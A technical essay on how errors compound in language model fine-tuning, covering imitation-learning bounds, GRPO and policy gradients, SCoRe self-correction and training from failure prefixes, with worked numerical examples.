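The method still won a major image-captioning contest in 2015. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* reports that it raised BLEU-4, a measure of word overlap with reference captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. A control that inserted random words in place of the network's own scored 29.2, so some of the gain came from training with noise. On CIDEr, another overlap measure, the random words produced about half the gain. A network trained entirely on its own samples scored 11.2 on BLEU-4, and on a grammar task the same training often produced invalid parse trees. The authors attribute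 these failures to the difficulty of learning from a barely trained network's output, but stale targets would also do harm, because training on the right states is of little use unless the targets suit those states.

### When cloning does not compound

The quadratic bound takes the per-step error rate as given, without addressing how low training can push that rate or whether that depends on length. In 2024, Foster, Block and Misra proved that cloning avoids the quadratic growth in error under certain conditions. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) restate this result for language models in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, and contrast it with earlier speculation, by Yann LeCun among others, that compounding errors are a fundamental limit of next-token prediction.

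Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that training can choose from, and suppose that it contains the expert. Training uses $n$ complete answers sampled from the expert and picks the policy with the lowest log loss, which is the loss SFT uses. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$D_H^2\big(\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi}, \mathbb{P}^{\pi^\star}\big) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The left side is the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over whole answers. It is 0 if they are identical and 2 if they never produce the same answer. The length of the answer does not appear on the right side. If a grader gives each whole answer a score between 0 and 1, the learner's average score is at most $D_H$ below the expert's, at any length.

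This works because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so minimising loss token by token is the same as fitting the distribution of whole answers, and a longer answer gives more evidence about the policy. If $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)$ is 50 and there are 10,000 examples, the squared distance is at most 0.01. For an expert who always answers the same way, the model then departs from the expert at one or more tokens in at most 1% of answers. Over 100 tokens, that is an error rate of about 0.01% per token. The earlier calculation assumed 1% per token, which would put an error in 63% of answers.

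In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) make a related argument against the name "exposure bias". Training on correct prefixes minimises the divergence between the data and the distribution the model samples from when it runs on its own, so the objective has the right target even though the model never sees its own text during training.

Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the set of policies, having an expert answer questions during training cannot improve the worst case. So the usual reason for preferring DAgger, that its error grows linearly rather than quadratically with the length of the answer, doesn't apply when the conditions hold. SFT meets some of these conditions much better than others.

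SFT uses log loss. Rohatgi and colleagues note that other common losses, such as squared error, can depend more on length even when the expert is in the set. The theorem requires the policy with the lowest loss, but developers usually stop after a few passes through the data, partly to avoid memorising it.

**Shared parameters.** SFT also meets this condition, because the transformers behind current language models use the same weights at every position. A separate policy for each position would multiply $\log|\Pi|$ by the length of the answer and bring back the dependence on length.

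A developer can't use the theorem to work out how many examples are enough. A model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each has $\log|\Pi|$ of about 90 billion, so with a million examples the bound is nearly 180,000 for a quantity that can't exceed 2. This counts every policy the parameters could encode, which is far too pessimistic because fine-tuning moves a pretrained model only a short way and most of those policies are out of reach, but no one knows the right count.

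The theorem assumes that the examples are independent samples from one expert, on the kinds of prompts the model will later receive. SFT datasets mix many writers and models, but the mixture can in principle count as one expert because it is itself a distribution over answers. The prompts are a bigger problem because users ask things that no dataset covers.

The condition SFT is least likely to meet is that the model can match the expert. A person writing an example may check a fact, use a calculator or rewrite the opening after finishing the end, and the text shows none of this. A model that must write from left to right without those aids may be unable to give the same answers, whatever its weights. Rohatgi and colleagues also list distilling a powerful teacher into a weaker student as a case where the model may not match the expert, and developers now make much of their supervised data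 this way.

Even if SFT met every condition, the model would be no better at returning to the expert's path after leaving it. But it would rarely leave, so its failures off that path could remain uncorrected and still do little harm. That would undermine the argument for the second stage.

### When the model cannot match the expert

Rohatgi and colleagues ask what happens when the expert lies outside the set of available policies, which they call misspecification. The learner can then do no better than the closest policy in the set. They measure how far it falls short of that by a factor $C$ in

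$$D_H^2\big(\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi}, \mathbb{P}^{\pi^\star}\big) \le C \cdot \min_{\pi\in\Pi} D_H^2\big(\mathbb{P}^{\pi}, \mathbb{P}^{\pi^\star}\big) + \text{(an error that vanishes with more data)}.$$

With ordinary log loss, $C$ can grow at least in proportion to the length of the answer. Ignoring constants, if the best available policy is at a squared distance of 0.001 from the expert, the policy that training selects could be at 0.1 for answers of 100 tokens. For answers of 1,000 tokens, it could be about as far from the expert as a policy can get, and more data of the same kind would not prevent this.

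The trouble arises because log loss adds up the penalties for an answer's tokens. A policy that badly fits a rare expert answer can incur a penalty that grows with length, however good its other answers are. A model with limited capacity may therefore learn to cover everything the expert might write at the expense of getting the usual case right. In the worst case, where a policy can give a token probability zero, $C$ is infinite. Ruling out near-zero probabilities keeps $C$ finite, but it can still grow with length. Log loss avoids the amplification if some policy in the set is close to the expert in chi-squared divergence, which is stricter than the Hellinger distance and can be infinite even when that distance is small.

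This damage is avoidable in principle. Rohatgi and colleagues show that an existing statistical method, the $\rho$-estimator, keeps $C$ constant at any length. It compares policies by how likely each makes whole answers, and it limits how much any single answer can count. It needs only the original examples, without rollouts from the learner or further questions to the expert, so the supervised data already contains the information needed to avoid compounding. But the method has to find the policy that does best against its strongest rival, which is computationally impractical for a large model.

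Two less demanding repairs help, but neither makes $C$ grow more slowly than the length. Training on several portions of the data and choosing among the results makes a bad outcome less likely. If the expert is a teacher model, mixing a little of the teacher's probability into the student's removes the infinite penalties. The paper proves that the limit on $C$ applies to any method that minimises a sum of per-token losses. Forward training, a predecessor of DAgger that fits one policy for each step in turn, has the same limit even though it trains on the learner's own states.

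In this theory, visiting the learner's states is not enough to escape the barrier, and the $\rho$-estimator escapes it without visiting them. This matters for the argument in the six premises, which attributes the second stage's benefit to the states it visits. The $\rho$-estimator differs from the other methods by evaluating whole answers. Reinforcement learning with one score per answer does this too, so it may help for a reason that has little to do with exposure bias. The theorem doesn't establish that it does, since the $\rho$-estimator learns by imitation, without a reward.

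The barrier is also less alarming than it sounds. The proof uses a task in which the best available policy is at a squared distance of $2^{-H}$ from the expert, where $H$ is the length. Even multiplied by $H$, this distance is too small for a user to notice. The proof also uses a separate policy for each position, which a transformer does not. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge the first limitation and leave a stronger construction as an open problem.

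They do have a result for shared parameters, in a simplified language model whose internal features are fixed. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can bring $C$ close to a constant in that setting. If the vocabulary has only two tokens, an efficient algorithm can divide the length-dependent factor by any fixed number, though larger numbers require more computation. These results show that errors can compound when a model can't match its examples, but not how much they compound in practice.

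### Evidence from models that continue their own text

Tianxing He and colleagues tested directly whether errors compound and found almost no effect. They trained a transformer on Wikipedia articles in the usual way. They then gave it the first 20 tokens of an article, followed by 20 to 60 more tokens from either the real article or the model itself, and had it write another 20. They divided the score of the continuations from real prefixes by the score of those from the model's own prefixes, so a ratio of 1 means the model's own text did no harm. On automatic measures of quality and diversity, the ratio was about 1.01 at most, and it stayed close to 1 as the prefix grew longer.

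Human raters agreed. After 60 tokens, they gave continuations from real prefixes 3.61 out of 5 for quality and those from the model's prefixes 3.59. The gap was larger, about 3%, for how well the continuation fitted its context, but it did not grow much with length either.

The researchers then deliberately damaged the real prefixes. Shuffling the words raised the score ratio to between 1.06 and 1.10. The harm shrank when they let the model write for longer before scoring it, an effect they call self-recovery. The quadratic bound, by contrast, assumes that a policy which leaves the expert's path never returns.

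But recovery here means returning to ordinary-looking prose. In one sample, the model continued its own text about Frank Headlam, an air force officer, by writing that he flew "Mitsubishi A6M Zero fighters in large numbers" just after the war. The sentence is fluent, but neither the automatic measures nor the raters' scores covered whether it was true. The experiment is good evidence that errors don't steadily make text less fluent, but much weaker evidence about correctness. In the running-sum task, where every reply had a single right answer, wrong answers in the history caused new ones.

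He and colleagues also tested ScratchGAN, a model trained on its own samples using feedback from a second network trained to distinguish them from real text. ScratchGAN mostly did better when continuing its own prefixes than when continuing real ones, so its training had removed the mismatch. But its developers acknowledged that its text was worse overall than that of a model trained by ordinary imitation. This suggests that removing exposure bias does not improve a model overall if the training signal used to remove it is poor.

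The results differ for a task with checkable steps. In *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a small model that searches for the passages needed to answer a question. At each step, the model reads the question and everything it has retrieved so far, then picks another passage. It doesn't generate text. Ordinary training shows it only correct histories, but on questions that need four passages, 70% of its histories at the third step contained a wrong passage, as did 89% at the fourth.

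Across all questions, the model found a missing passage 67% of the time when its history contained no mistakes and 28% of the time when it contained a mistake. Much of that gap arose because mistakes are more common on hard questions. To isolate the effect of the mistakes, the researchers deleted the wrong passages from the same histories, and the success rate rose from 20.8% to 32.1%. The model's own errors therefore lowered its success rate by about 11 points, much less than the 39-point gap in the raw comparison.

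They then trained the model with a method like DAgger. In each round, half of the training histories came from the current model's own searches, and the target was a correct passage still missing from the history. The rest of the training stayed the same. The new model did about as well as the old one from clean histories and recovered far more often from histories with mistakes. The argument for the second stage predicts this pattern, although the method supplied a correct target at every step and used no reward.

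### What a model can still revise

Learning to recover from errors helps only if recovery is still possible. A language model can't erase a token it has written, so it can only repair an error by writing more. Whether that works depends on how someone will read or grade the answer. If the reply must be a single number and the model has written 48 instead of 42, even the best expert could not correct it. If the model may show its working and the grader reads only the last line, the expert could write "that should be 42" and continue.

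Recoverability measures this difference. For an answer that earns a single reward of 0 or 1, $u$ is the most that one token can lower an expert's chance of finishing correctly. Suppose the model disagrees with the expert at 1% of the states it visits over 100 steps. If one error can ruin the answer, $u$ is 1, and the bound allows the model to lose all of the reward. If one error lowers the expert's chance by at most 2 percentage points, $u$ is 0.02, and the model can lose at most 0.02 of reward on average.

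Long reasoning that backtracks moves a task from the first case towards the second, because a model that can return to a wrong intermediate step uses some extra tokens to fix it instead of getting the whole answer wrong. Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, describe good reasoning as continual self-correction, and argue that SFT cannot teach it because its examples imply that every earlier step was right. Their paper is a position piece with no experiment on this point, but the link between backtracking and recovering from errors doesn't depend on it.

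Backtracking also makes recovery more necessary, because it lengthens the chain of reasoning. If one token in 1,000 contained an error that the model could never repair, a chain of 10,000 tokens would contain no errors in only about one of 22,000 attempts. A model that regularly solves problems over chains of that length must either make far fewer errors than this or repair most of them.

A model can't always revise its errors. Near the end of its token budget, for example, it has no room to start again. $u$ is also a worst case over every possible action, including ending the answer at once, which a language model can always do. The formal bound is therefore too pessimistic for most real tasks, and a better guide is the average harm done by the errors a model actually makes. Qiu and colleagues' retriever shows that a mistake can do little harm even when it is permanent. The wrong passage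 stayed in the history for the rest of the search, but the retriever could still find the right ones.

A model that can backtrack has not necessarily learned when to do it. Supervised examples that contain errors followed by corrections can teach some of this, in which case Shen and colleagues' objection no longer fully applies. But those errors come from whoever wrote the examples, and the model may make different ones. Qiu and colleagues measured how much this matters for their retriever. Inserting artificial mistakes into correct histories gave about half the benefit of training on the model's current mistakes. Collecting the model's own mistakes once, at the start, gave little more. The rest came from collecting them again in every round, as the model changed and began to make new ones.

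## How on-policy reinforcement learning corrects an error

The retriever that learned to keep searching after its own mistakes had a correct target at every step, but reinforcement learning usually has only a score for the finished answer. Training has to use that score to adjust the probability of each of several hundred tokens, most of which did not affect the result.

### From a score to a gradient

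Leaving the KL penalty aside for now, the aim for a prompt $x$ is to raise the average reward

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y).$$

The parameters $\theta$ affect how likely each answer is but not what reward it earns. The gradient, which is the direction in which to move the parameters, is therefore

$$\nabla J = \sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Nobody can list every possible answer. But $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla \log \pi$, which turns the sum into an average over answers that the model itself writes, and sampling can estimate an average:

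$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\, r(x,y) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Each term $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$ points in the direction that makes that token more likely in that state. SFT follows the same direction for the tokens in its examples. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) puts both methods in one formula, where they differ only in the source of the text and the weight on each token. The weight is always 1 in SFT and depends on the score in RL.

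With rewards of 0 and 1, the formula raises the probability of right answers and gives wrong ones a weight of zero. Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities must sum to 1, so no update can raise them all. If the constant is the average score for the prompt, the weight becomes the advantage. For a model that is right 66% of the time, a right answer gets a weight of +0.34 and a wrong one −0.66. This makes the gradient estimate less noisy and directly lowers the probability of wrong answers.

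The same gradient looks different from the point of view of a single state. Before a network outputs probabilities, it computes a raw number, or logit, for each possible token. Suppose the logit $z_{s,a}$ for token $a$ in state $s$ could move independently of all the others. Then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_{s,a}} = P(s)\;\pi(a \mid s)\;\big[Q(s,a) - V(s)\big],$$

where $P(s)$ is the chance that a rollout reaches $s$, $V(s)$ is the average final score of the rollouts that do, and $Q(s,a)$ is the average score of those that then write $a$. This is a simple case of the policy gradient theorem, which *Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch* (2025) credits to Sutton and colleagues' work of 1999. RL does train on the learner's own states, as the argument for the second stage requires, but it trains on each one in proportion to how often the model gets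 there.

### Group relative policy optimization

DeepSeek's algorithm for estimating this gradient is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced and DeepSeek-R1 also used. For each prompt it works as follows:

1. Sample a group of $G$ answers from the current model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$.
2. Score each answer, giving $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
3. Normalise the scores into advantages, $\hat A_i = \big(r_i - \text{mean}(r)\big)/\text{std}(r)$. If 6 of 8 answers are right, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73.
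4. Give every token of answer $i$ the same advantage $\hat A_i$.
5. Update the model to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big) - \beta\,\text{KL}, \qquad \rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}.$$

The ratio $\rho$ matters when developers make several updates on one batch of answers, because after the first update the model differs slightly from the one that wrote them. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the clip stops a token in a good answer from contributing to the update once its probability is 20% above what it was when the model wrote the answer. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch, so the ratio was always 1 and the clip never applied.

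The KL penalty limits drift over the whole run. *DeepSeekMath* estimates it at each token as $q - \log q - 1$, where $q = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$. The estimate is zero when both models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. If training has raised a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, then $q$ is 0.25 and the estimate is 0.64. With the paper's coefficient of 0.04, the penalty is about 0.025.

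An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a critic, a second network trained to predict the score. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes that a critic is typically as large as the model being trained, and GRPO avoids needing one by using the group's average score as the baseline. The average is more accurate when the group is larger, so, as Lambert explains, developers often run GRPO with far more answers per prompt than PPO. *DeepSeekMath*, for example, sampled 64 answers per prompt. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that with enough data GRPO does as well as an idealised algorithm that is given the policy's true value function.

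A critic can also predict the score partway through an answer, but the group's average covers only whole answers. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that GRPO therefore has no explicit way to credit one step more than another.

### How one score reaches the wrong token

GRPO corrects the error by comparing answers, without locating it. Every rollout in the arithmetic example begins with "6 × 7 =", and because the advantages in a group add up to zero, the updates to the probabilities of those shared tokens cancel (exactly, if the answers are equally long). The token 42 appears mostly in answers that scored well and 48 mostly in answers that scored badly, so over many rollouts the updates make 42 more likely and 48 less likely.

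Any one rollout can mislead. Take a model that makes a wrong turn with probability 0.3. It succeeds 90% of the time if it avoids the wrong turn, and recovers 10% of the time if it doesn't, so its success rate is

$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 66\%.$$

34% of rollouts fail, including 7% of all rollouts that took the right turn and went wrong later. About a fifth of failures therefore push the model away from a correct choice, and about one success in 22 reinforces the wrong turn.

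Training also changes the probabilities of tokens that don't affect the score. Suppose four answers in a group of eight use "so" where the other four use "hence". The two halves have the same expected score, but by chance their averages will typically differ by about 0.33, compared with a true difference of 0.8 at the turn that matters. A group of 64 cuts the chance difference to 0.12, but a long answer contains hundreds of such choices, and each group shifts all their probabilities slightly at random. These shifts average out only over many groups.

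Several methods try to assign credit more finely. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring every reasoning step and giving each token the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps. This did better on two benchmarks than one score per answer, but it needs a second model that can judge steps. Li and Cai use only final scores. They merge rollouts that begin identically into a tree, and credit an action with the average score of the rollouts that took it minus the average score of all rollouts that reached the same point. This estimates $Q(s,a) - V(s)$ directly, but only where rollouts share a beginning and then split.

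The GiGPO algorithm compares actions taken from the same environment state. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found that GiGPO improved individual moves in FrozenLake, a small grid game where rollouts often pass through the same square. It gave no consistent improvement on a programming task, where two rollouts rarely reach the same state.

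### Avoiding the wrong turn or recovering from it

In the example, the model could raise its score by taking the wrong turn less often or by recovering from it more often. The reward itself does not favour either change, since a model that never takes the wrong turn succeeds 90% of the time, and so does one that takes it as often as before but recovers 90% of the time.

The gradient favours avoiding the wrong turn over recovering from it. With a separate logit for each choice, the state formula gives $1 \times 0.3 \times (0.10 - 0.66) = -0.168$ for the wrong turn and $0.3 \times 0.1 \times (1 - 0.1) = 0.027$ for recovery. The recovery gradient is smaller in magnitude because the model can learn from a recovery only when it takes the wrong turn and then happens to recover.

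| | Wrong turn 30% of the time | Wrong turn 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 66% | 86% |
| Gradient against the wrong turn | 0.168 | 0.038 |
| Gradient towards recovery | 0.027 | 0.0045 |
| Gain if recovery rose from 10% to 90% | 24 points | 4 points |

At the start, the gradient towards avoiding wrong turns is six times as strong as the gradient towards recovering from them. Both weaken as wrong turns become rare. If both choices follow these gradients from the start, recovery rises from 10% to only about 13% by the time wrong turns have fallen to 5%. GRPO's normalisation doesn't change this path, because it divides both gradients by the same number. Sampling makes the problem worse, because when wrong turns are at 5% and recovery is at 10%, only one in 25 groups of eight rollouts contains a recovery.

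So plain RL mostly teaches this model to avoid the error, and it stops teaching recovery as the error disappears. This matters little on the training prompts. But on new problems where the model again makes the error 30% of the time, it would succeed 67% of the time, which is almost the same as before RL.

*PivotOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. When a model learns from actions it samples itself, the expected update to an action's logit is the action's probability times the difference between its training signal and the average signal. This holds whether the signal is a reward or a teacher's judgement. The update is therefore close to zero for an action that the model almost never takes.

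Their measurements come from ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent does chores by typing commands. A solver that knows the full state of the house can identify the first action that took the agent further from its goal. Qwen3-8B failed 111 of 140 tasks, and 72 of the failures contained such an action. When the researchers replayed those 72 runs from the mistake onwards, the model succeeded 8% of the time. Replacing the mistaken action with the solver's raised the success rate to 59%. Leaving the mistake in place and supplying the solver's next two actions raised it to 58%. Avoiding the mistake therefore helped about as much as recovering from it, as in the example.

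The researchers then trained the model with on-policy distillation, using a copy of the model with extra information as the teacher. The median probability of the original mistake fell from 0.999 to less than 0.00001, but the probability of the solver's action stayed below 1% at every one of these turns. Failures that followed a mistake fell only from 51% to 49% of tasks. A model with many options can unlearn one mistake and make another, unlike the model in the example, which has only two options and so chooses the right one when it rejects the wrong one.

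The example also gives each choice its own logit, but a real network uses the same weights in every state, so training in one state can improve or damage behaviour in others.

### SCoRe

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested whether RL can teach a model to correct itself. Their method, SCoRe, gives the model two attempts at a problem. Between attempts, the model receives a fixed instruction saying that its solution might contain an error and asking it to correct the error if there is one. The model gets no hint about whether its first answer was right.

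Before any further training, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of 500 competition mathematics problems on its first attempt but 41.4% on its second, because it changed far more correct answers to incorrect ones than the reverse.

The researchers first tried two forms of supervised fine-tuning on the model's own text. STaR kept transcripts in which the model had corrected a wrong answer. Pair-SFT joined a wrong answer to a separately sampled right one. The researchers also ran each method with added examples in which both answers were right, to teach the model when to leave an answer unchanged.

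| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong answers made right | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with right–right pairs | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with right–right pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

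The last two columns are shares of all problems. The best supervised version gained 1.8 points from its second attempt, and in one version the second attempt no longer changed whether any answer was correct.

To find out why, the researchers tested Pair-SFT throughout training on two sets of first attempts, a fixed set from the model before training and a set from the current model. The model kept getting better at correcting the fixed set, on both new problems and training problems, but got substantially worse at correcting its own current attempts. The two sets covered the same problems and differed only in the source of the first attempts, so the comparison is close to the prefix swap required by the definition of a learner-state failure. The result is strong evidence for the third premise, because the training examples did contain corrections of mistakes the model itself had once made.

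The same pattern appears in programming. Pair-SFT raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's success at repairing another model's faulty programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, nearly matching SCoRe's 60.6%. But when the fine-tuned model revised its own programs on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, its second attempts scored 1.8 points lower than its first. Before fine-tuning, the model's second attempts had scored 3.0 points higher.

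On-policy data should fix that mismatch, so Kumar and colleagues next ran ordinary RL over the two attempts, rewarding a correct second answer. Both attempts improved, but the gap between them did not grow, and the model soon stopped proposing a different answer the second time. They explain that the model can get the same reward on the training problems by improving a poor first answer or by giving the best answer immediately and repeating it, but only the first strategy would help on new problems.

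This resembles the preference for avoidance in the example, but separate logits can't explain it, because this run did not train the first attempt. The first attempt still improved, presumably because the same weights produce both answers, so learning to solve the problem on the second attempt also helps on the first.

SCoRe counters the collapse in two stages. Stage I rewards the second attempt and applies a strong KL penalty to the first, which holds the first attempts close to those of the original model. The model therefore goes on making its usual mistakes and can only gain reward by correcting them. Stage II rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second,

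$$b = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two scores, 0 or 1, and $\alpha$ is ideally above 1. Repairing a wrong answer earns the bonus, spoiling a right one costs the same amount, and repeating an answer earns nothing extra.

With the bonus, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns $1 + \alpha$ over both attempts, which is more than the 2 for being right twice. If training credited the first attempt with that total, the bonus would encourage wrong first answers. The mathematics results show no sign of this, since first attempts were right 60.0% of the time with and without the bonus.

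After training with SCoRe, the model's second attempts at mathematics problems were 4.4 points more accurate than its first, whereas before training they were 11.2 points less accurate. Kumar and colleagues report this as a 15.6-point gain in self-correction. But 14.4 of those points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2, or six problems out of 500, came from correcting more wrong ones. The model had fewer wrong answers to correct because its first attempts had improved, and the share it corrected rose from about 10% to 14.5%. Still, although SCoRe was designed to teach the model to correct its mistakes, it mostly taught it to answer better on the first attempt and leave right answers unchanged.

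On HumanEval, the gain came mainly from correcting wrong first attempts. The share of problems that were wrong on the first attempt and right on the second rose from 7.9% to 15.2%, while first-attempt accuracy fell slightly, from 53.7% to 52.4%. The second attempt raised accuracy by 12.2 points. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the increase in corrections amounts to 12 programs.

Removing parts of the method confirms that each contributes. On mathematics, ordinary RL on single answers gave the most accurate first attempts, at 61.8%, but second attempts were 2.4 points less accurate than the first. With the full method, the second attempt added 4.4 points. That gain fell to 2.2 points without Stage I and to 2.6 without the bonus. Replacing RL with STaR in Stage II also cut the gain to 2.2 points and lowered accuracy on both attempts. The researchers trained only one round of correction,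 on models that are now old.

### When plain reinforcement learning teaches recovery

Zhu and colleagues found nearly the opposite of the collapse. They trained Qwen3-4B with ordinary GRPO on multi-turn tasks, then tested the model from before and after training in identical states just after an error. RL raised the success rate from 38.6% to 51.3% in FrozenLake and from 22.9% to 38.5% on the programming task.

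The trained model's individual decisions did not improve on average. In states drawn equally from both models' runs, it chose the better move in only 42.8% of FrozenLake states and wrote the better program in 46.8% of programming states. In states that followed an error, however, it did better about two-thirds of the time.

The RL-trained model also needed enough turns to correct its errors. The researchers gave each model eight tries per task and counted the task as solved if any try succeeded. With the full number of turns, RL raised success in FrozenLake from 61.6% to 72.4%. With a quarter of the turns, RL lowered success from 30.3% to 28.7% in FrozenLake and from 34.0% to 29.2% on the programming task. The model had learned to recover from errors, but on the programming task the quality of its individual programs fell steadily during training.

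The state formula can accommodate this. SCoRe's model had to find its own mistakes without help, whereas the agent in these tasks sees what each action did. The programming task, for instance, returns test results after every submission. Recovery was therefore common before training. If recovery in the worked example starts at 38.6% instead of 10%, the push against the wrong turn is only 1.5 times the push towards recovery (0.108 and 0.071). If recovery reaches 80%, the push towards recovery is the larger of the two (0.048 and 0.021). A wrong turn that the model can usually repair barely reduces the reward, so the model gets little training signal to avoid it. Whichever improves first, avoiding the wrong turn or recovering from it, weakens the training signal for the other.

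Zhu and colleagues varied the number of turns allowed during training so that errors would again reduce the model's chance of success. A model with few turns left can't spare one for a retry, so it gains more from getting early actions right. In FrozenLake, this raised the success rate to 37.6% with a quarter of the turns and kept it at 73.5% with all of them. On the programming task, the corresponding rates were 38.1% and 61.2%, and the quality of individual programs no longer declined.

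The recovery figures are limited because the researchers created the errors artificially, using random moves in FrozenLake and code that a smaller model had damaged. They describe these states as proxies, and some may be states that neither model would reach by itself.

### Starting rollouts after the error

If errors are too rare for the model to get enough practice recovering from them, developers can start rollouts at the errors. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) proposed an algorithm that could start from states drawn from a chosen restart distribution instead of always starting at the beginning of the task.

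*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) shows how much the choice of starting states can matter. For each state, it divides the share of time the best policy spends there by the chance that training starts there, then takes the largest ratio. For plain policy gradients, the bound on the number of updates grows with the square of this ratio. The paper also proves that such methods cannot fully avoid depending on the ratio, even with exact gradients. A variant called the natural policy gradient avoids this dependence, but the proof assumes exact gradients and a separate parameter for every action in every state. The ratio covers only states that the best policy visits, so it includes recovery states only if even the best available model still makes errors.

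*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to problems that a model almost always solves. If a model gets a problem right 127 times out of 128, then 88% of groups of 16 rollouts contain no failure. Every advantage in those groups is zero, so the model learns nothing from them. The researchers sampled 128 answers to each of 7,500 mathematics problems from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. For each of the 2,147 problems with between one and seven failures, they cut off one wrong answer at nine different points. They kept the prefix from which the model's success rate was closest to 50%, where scores vary most, and ran RL from those prefixes.

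In the worked example, starting every rollout after the wrong turn makes the recovery gradient $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$, no matter how rare the wrong turn has become. That is 20 times the 0.0045 that ordinary rollouts give when the wrong turn has a 5% probability.

Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 44.5%. RL on the same problems from the beginning reached only 40.7%. RL on an equal number of new, harder problems reached 44.0%, which makes it a good comparison, because the two models score almost the same but learned from different states. Kim and colleagues tested how each continued from the first 30% of one of its own wrong answers:

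| Model | Accuracy from the start | Accuracy after 30% of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 50.3% | 38.3% |
| RL on new, harder problems | 53.1% | 36.2% |
| RL from failure prefixes | 53.4% | 46.9% |

Ordinary RL improved the score without improving recovery, as expected from the example when a model's errors are rare. The test covers 131 problems and measures how well each model recovers from its own wrong answers. A model that no longer makes its simpler mistakes may have had harder ones to recover from, which could explain some of the difference.

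Training on failure prefixes improved recovery from errors but made the model worse at continuing correct answers. Given the first 30% of a correct answer, it reached 65.5%, compared with 70.3% before RL, apparently because it abandoned correct reasoning too often. Mixing in the problems that the model did not yet reliably solve reduced the benefit, to 42.3%, and the researchers could not establish why.

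Collecting rare failures and testing where to cut them takes the most work. Cutting every wrong answer at its midpoint made the testing unnecessary and still reached 44.3%. Longer training on the same prefixes brought no further gain, but collecting new failures from the improved model raised the average to 45.0%, which suggests that the old prefixes no longer matched its mistakes. These results all come from one small model and one subject.

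*Self-ReSET* (2026) uses the same idea for safety. It stores prefixes where the model's own reasoning became unsafe and starts RL rollouts from them, so the model can learn to return to a safe answer. It never collects new prefixes from rollouts that began with a stored one, which prevents errors from compounding in the collection.

A better starting state doesn't help if the model never takes the right action there. *PivotOPD* addresses this by having a teacher name a good action at each mistake and on the next turn or two. The model writes a response with that action as a hint, and training makes the response more likely without the hint. On the 72 replayed ALFWorld mistakes, the original model recovered 8.3% of the time, and the model trained with standard on-policy distillation recovered 20.3% of the time. Training only on the action that would have avoided the mistake, alongside ordinary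 RL, raised recovery to 45.8%. Learning to avoid errors can therefore also improve recovery, which would not happen if each state had separate logits. Also training on the recovery actions raised the rate to 72.7%.

The effect on completed tasks was much smaller. A smaller model of the same family succeeded on 72.5% of ALFWorld tasks with avoidance training alone and 73.7% with the full method. When a model rarely makes the errors it has learned to repair, even a large improvement in recovery can raise its score only slightly.

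## What supervised training must make reachable first

The argument's fifth premise is that the model can already produce good behaviour. When it can't, developers usually use supervised fine-tuning to give RL a usable starting policy, which is called a warm start.

### Effective support

A language model gives almost every token some probability, so in principle it could write any answer. For training, the question is whether it writes a good one often enough. Zhao and colleagues make this precise with a threshold $\epsilon$. Let $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the share of steps, averaged over prompts and rollouts, in which policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and writes token $a$. The policy's effective support is then

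$$\mathcal{E}_\epsilon(\pi) = \{(s,a) : d^{\pi}(s,a) \ge \epsilon\}.$$

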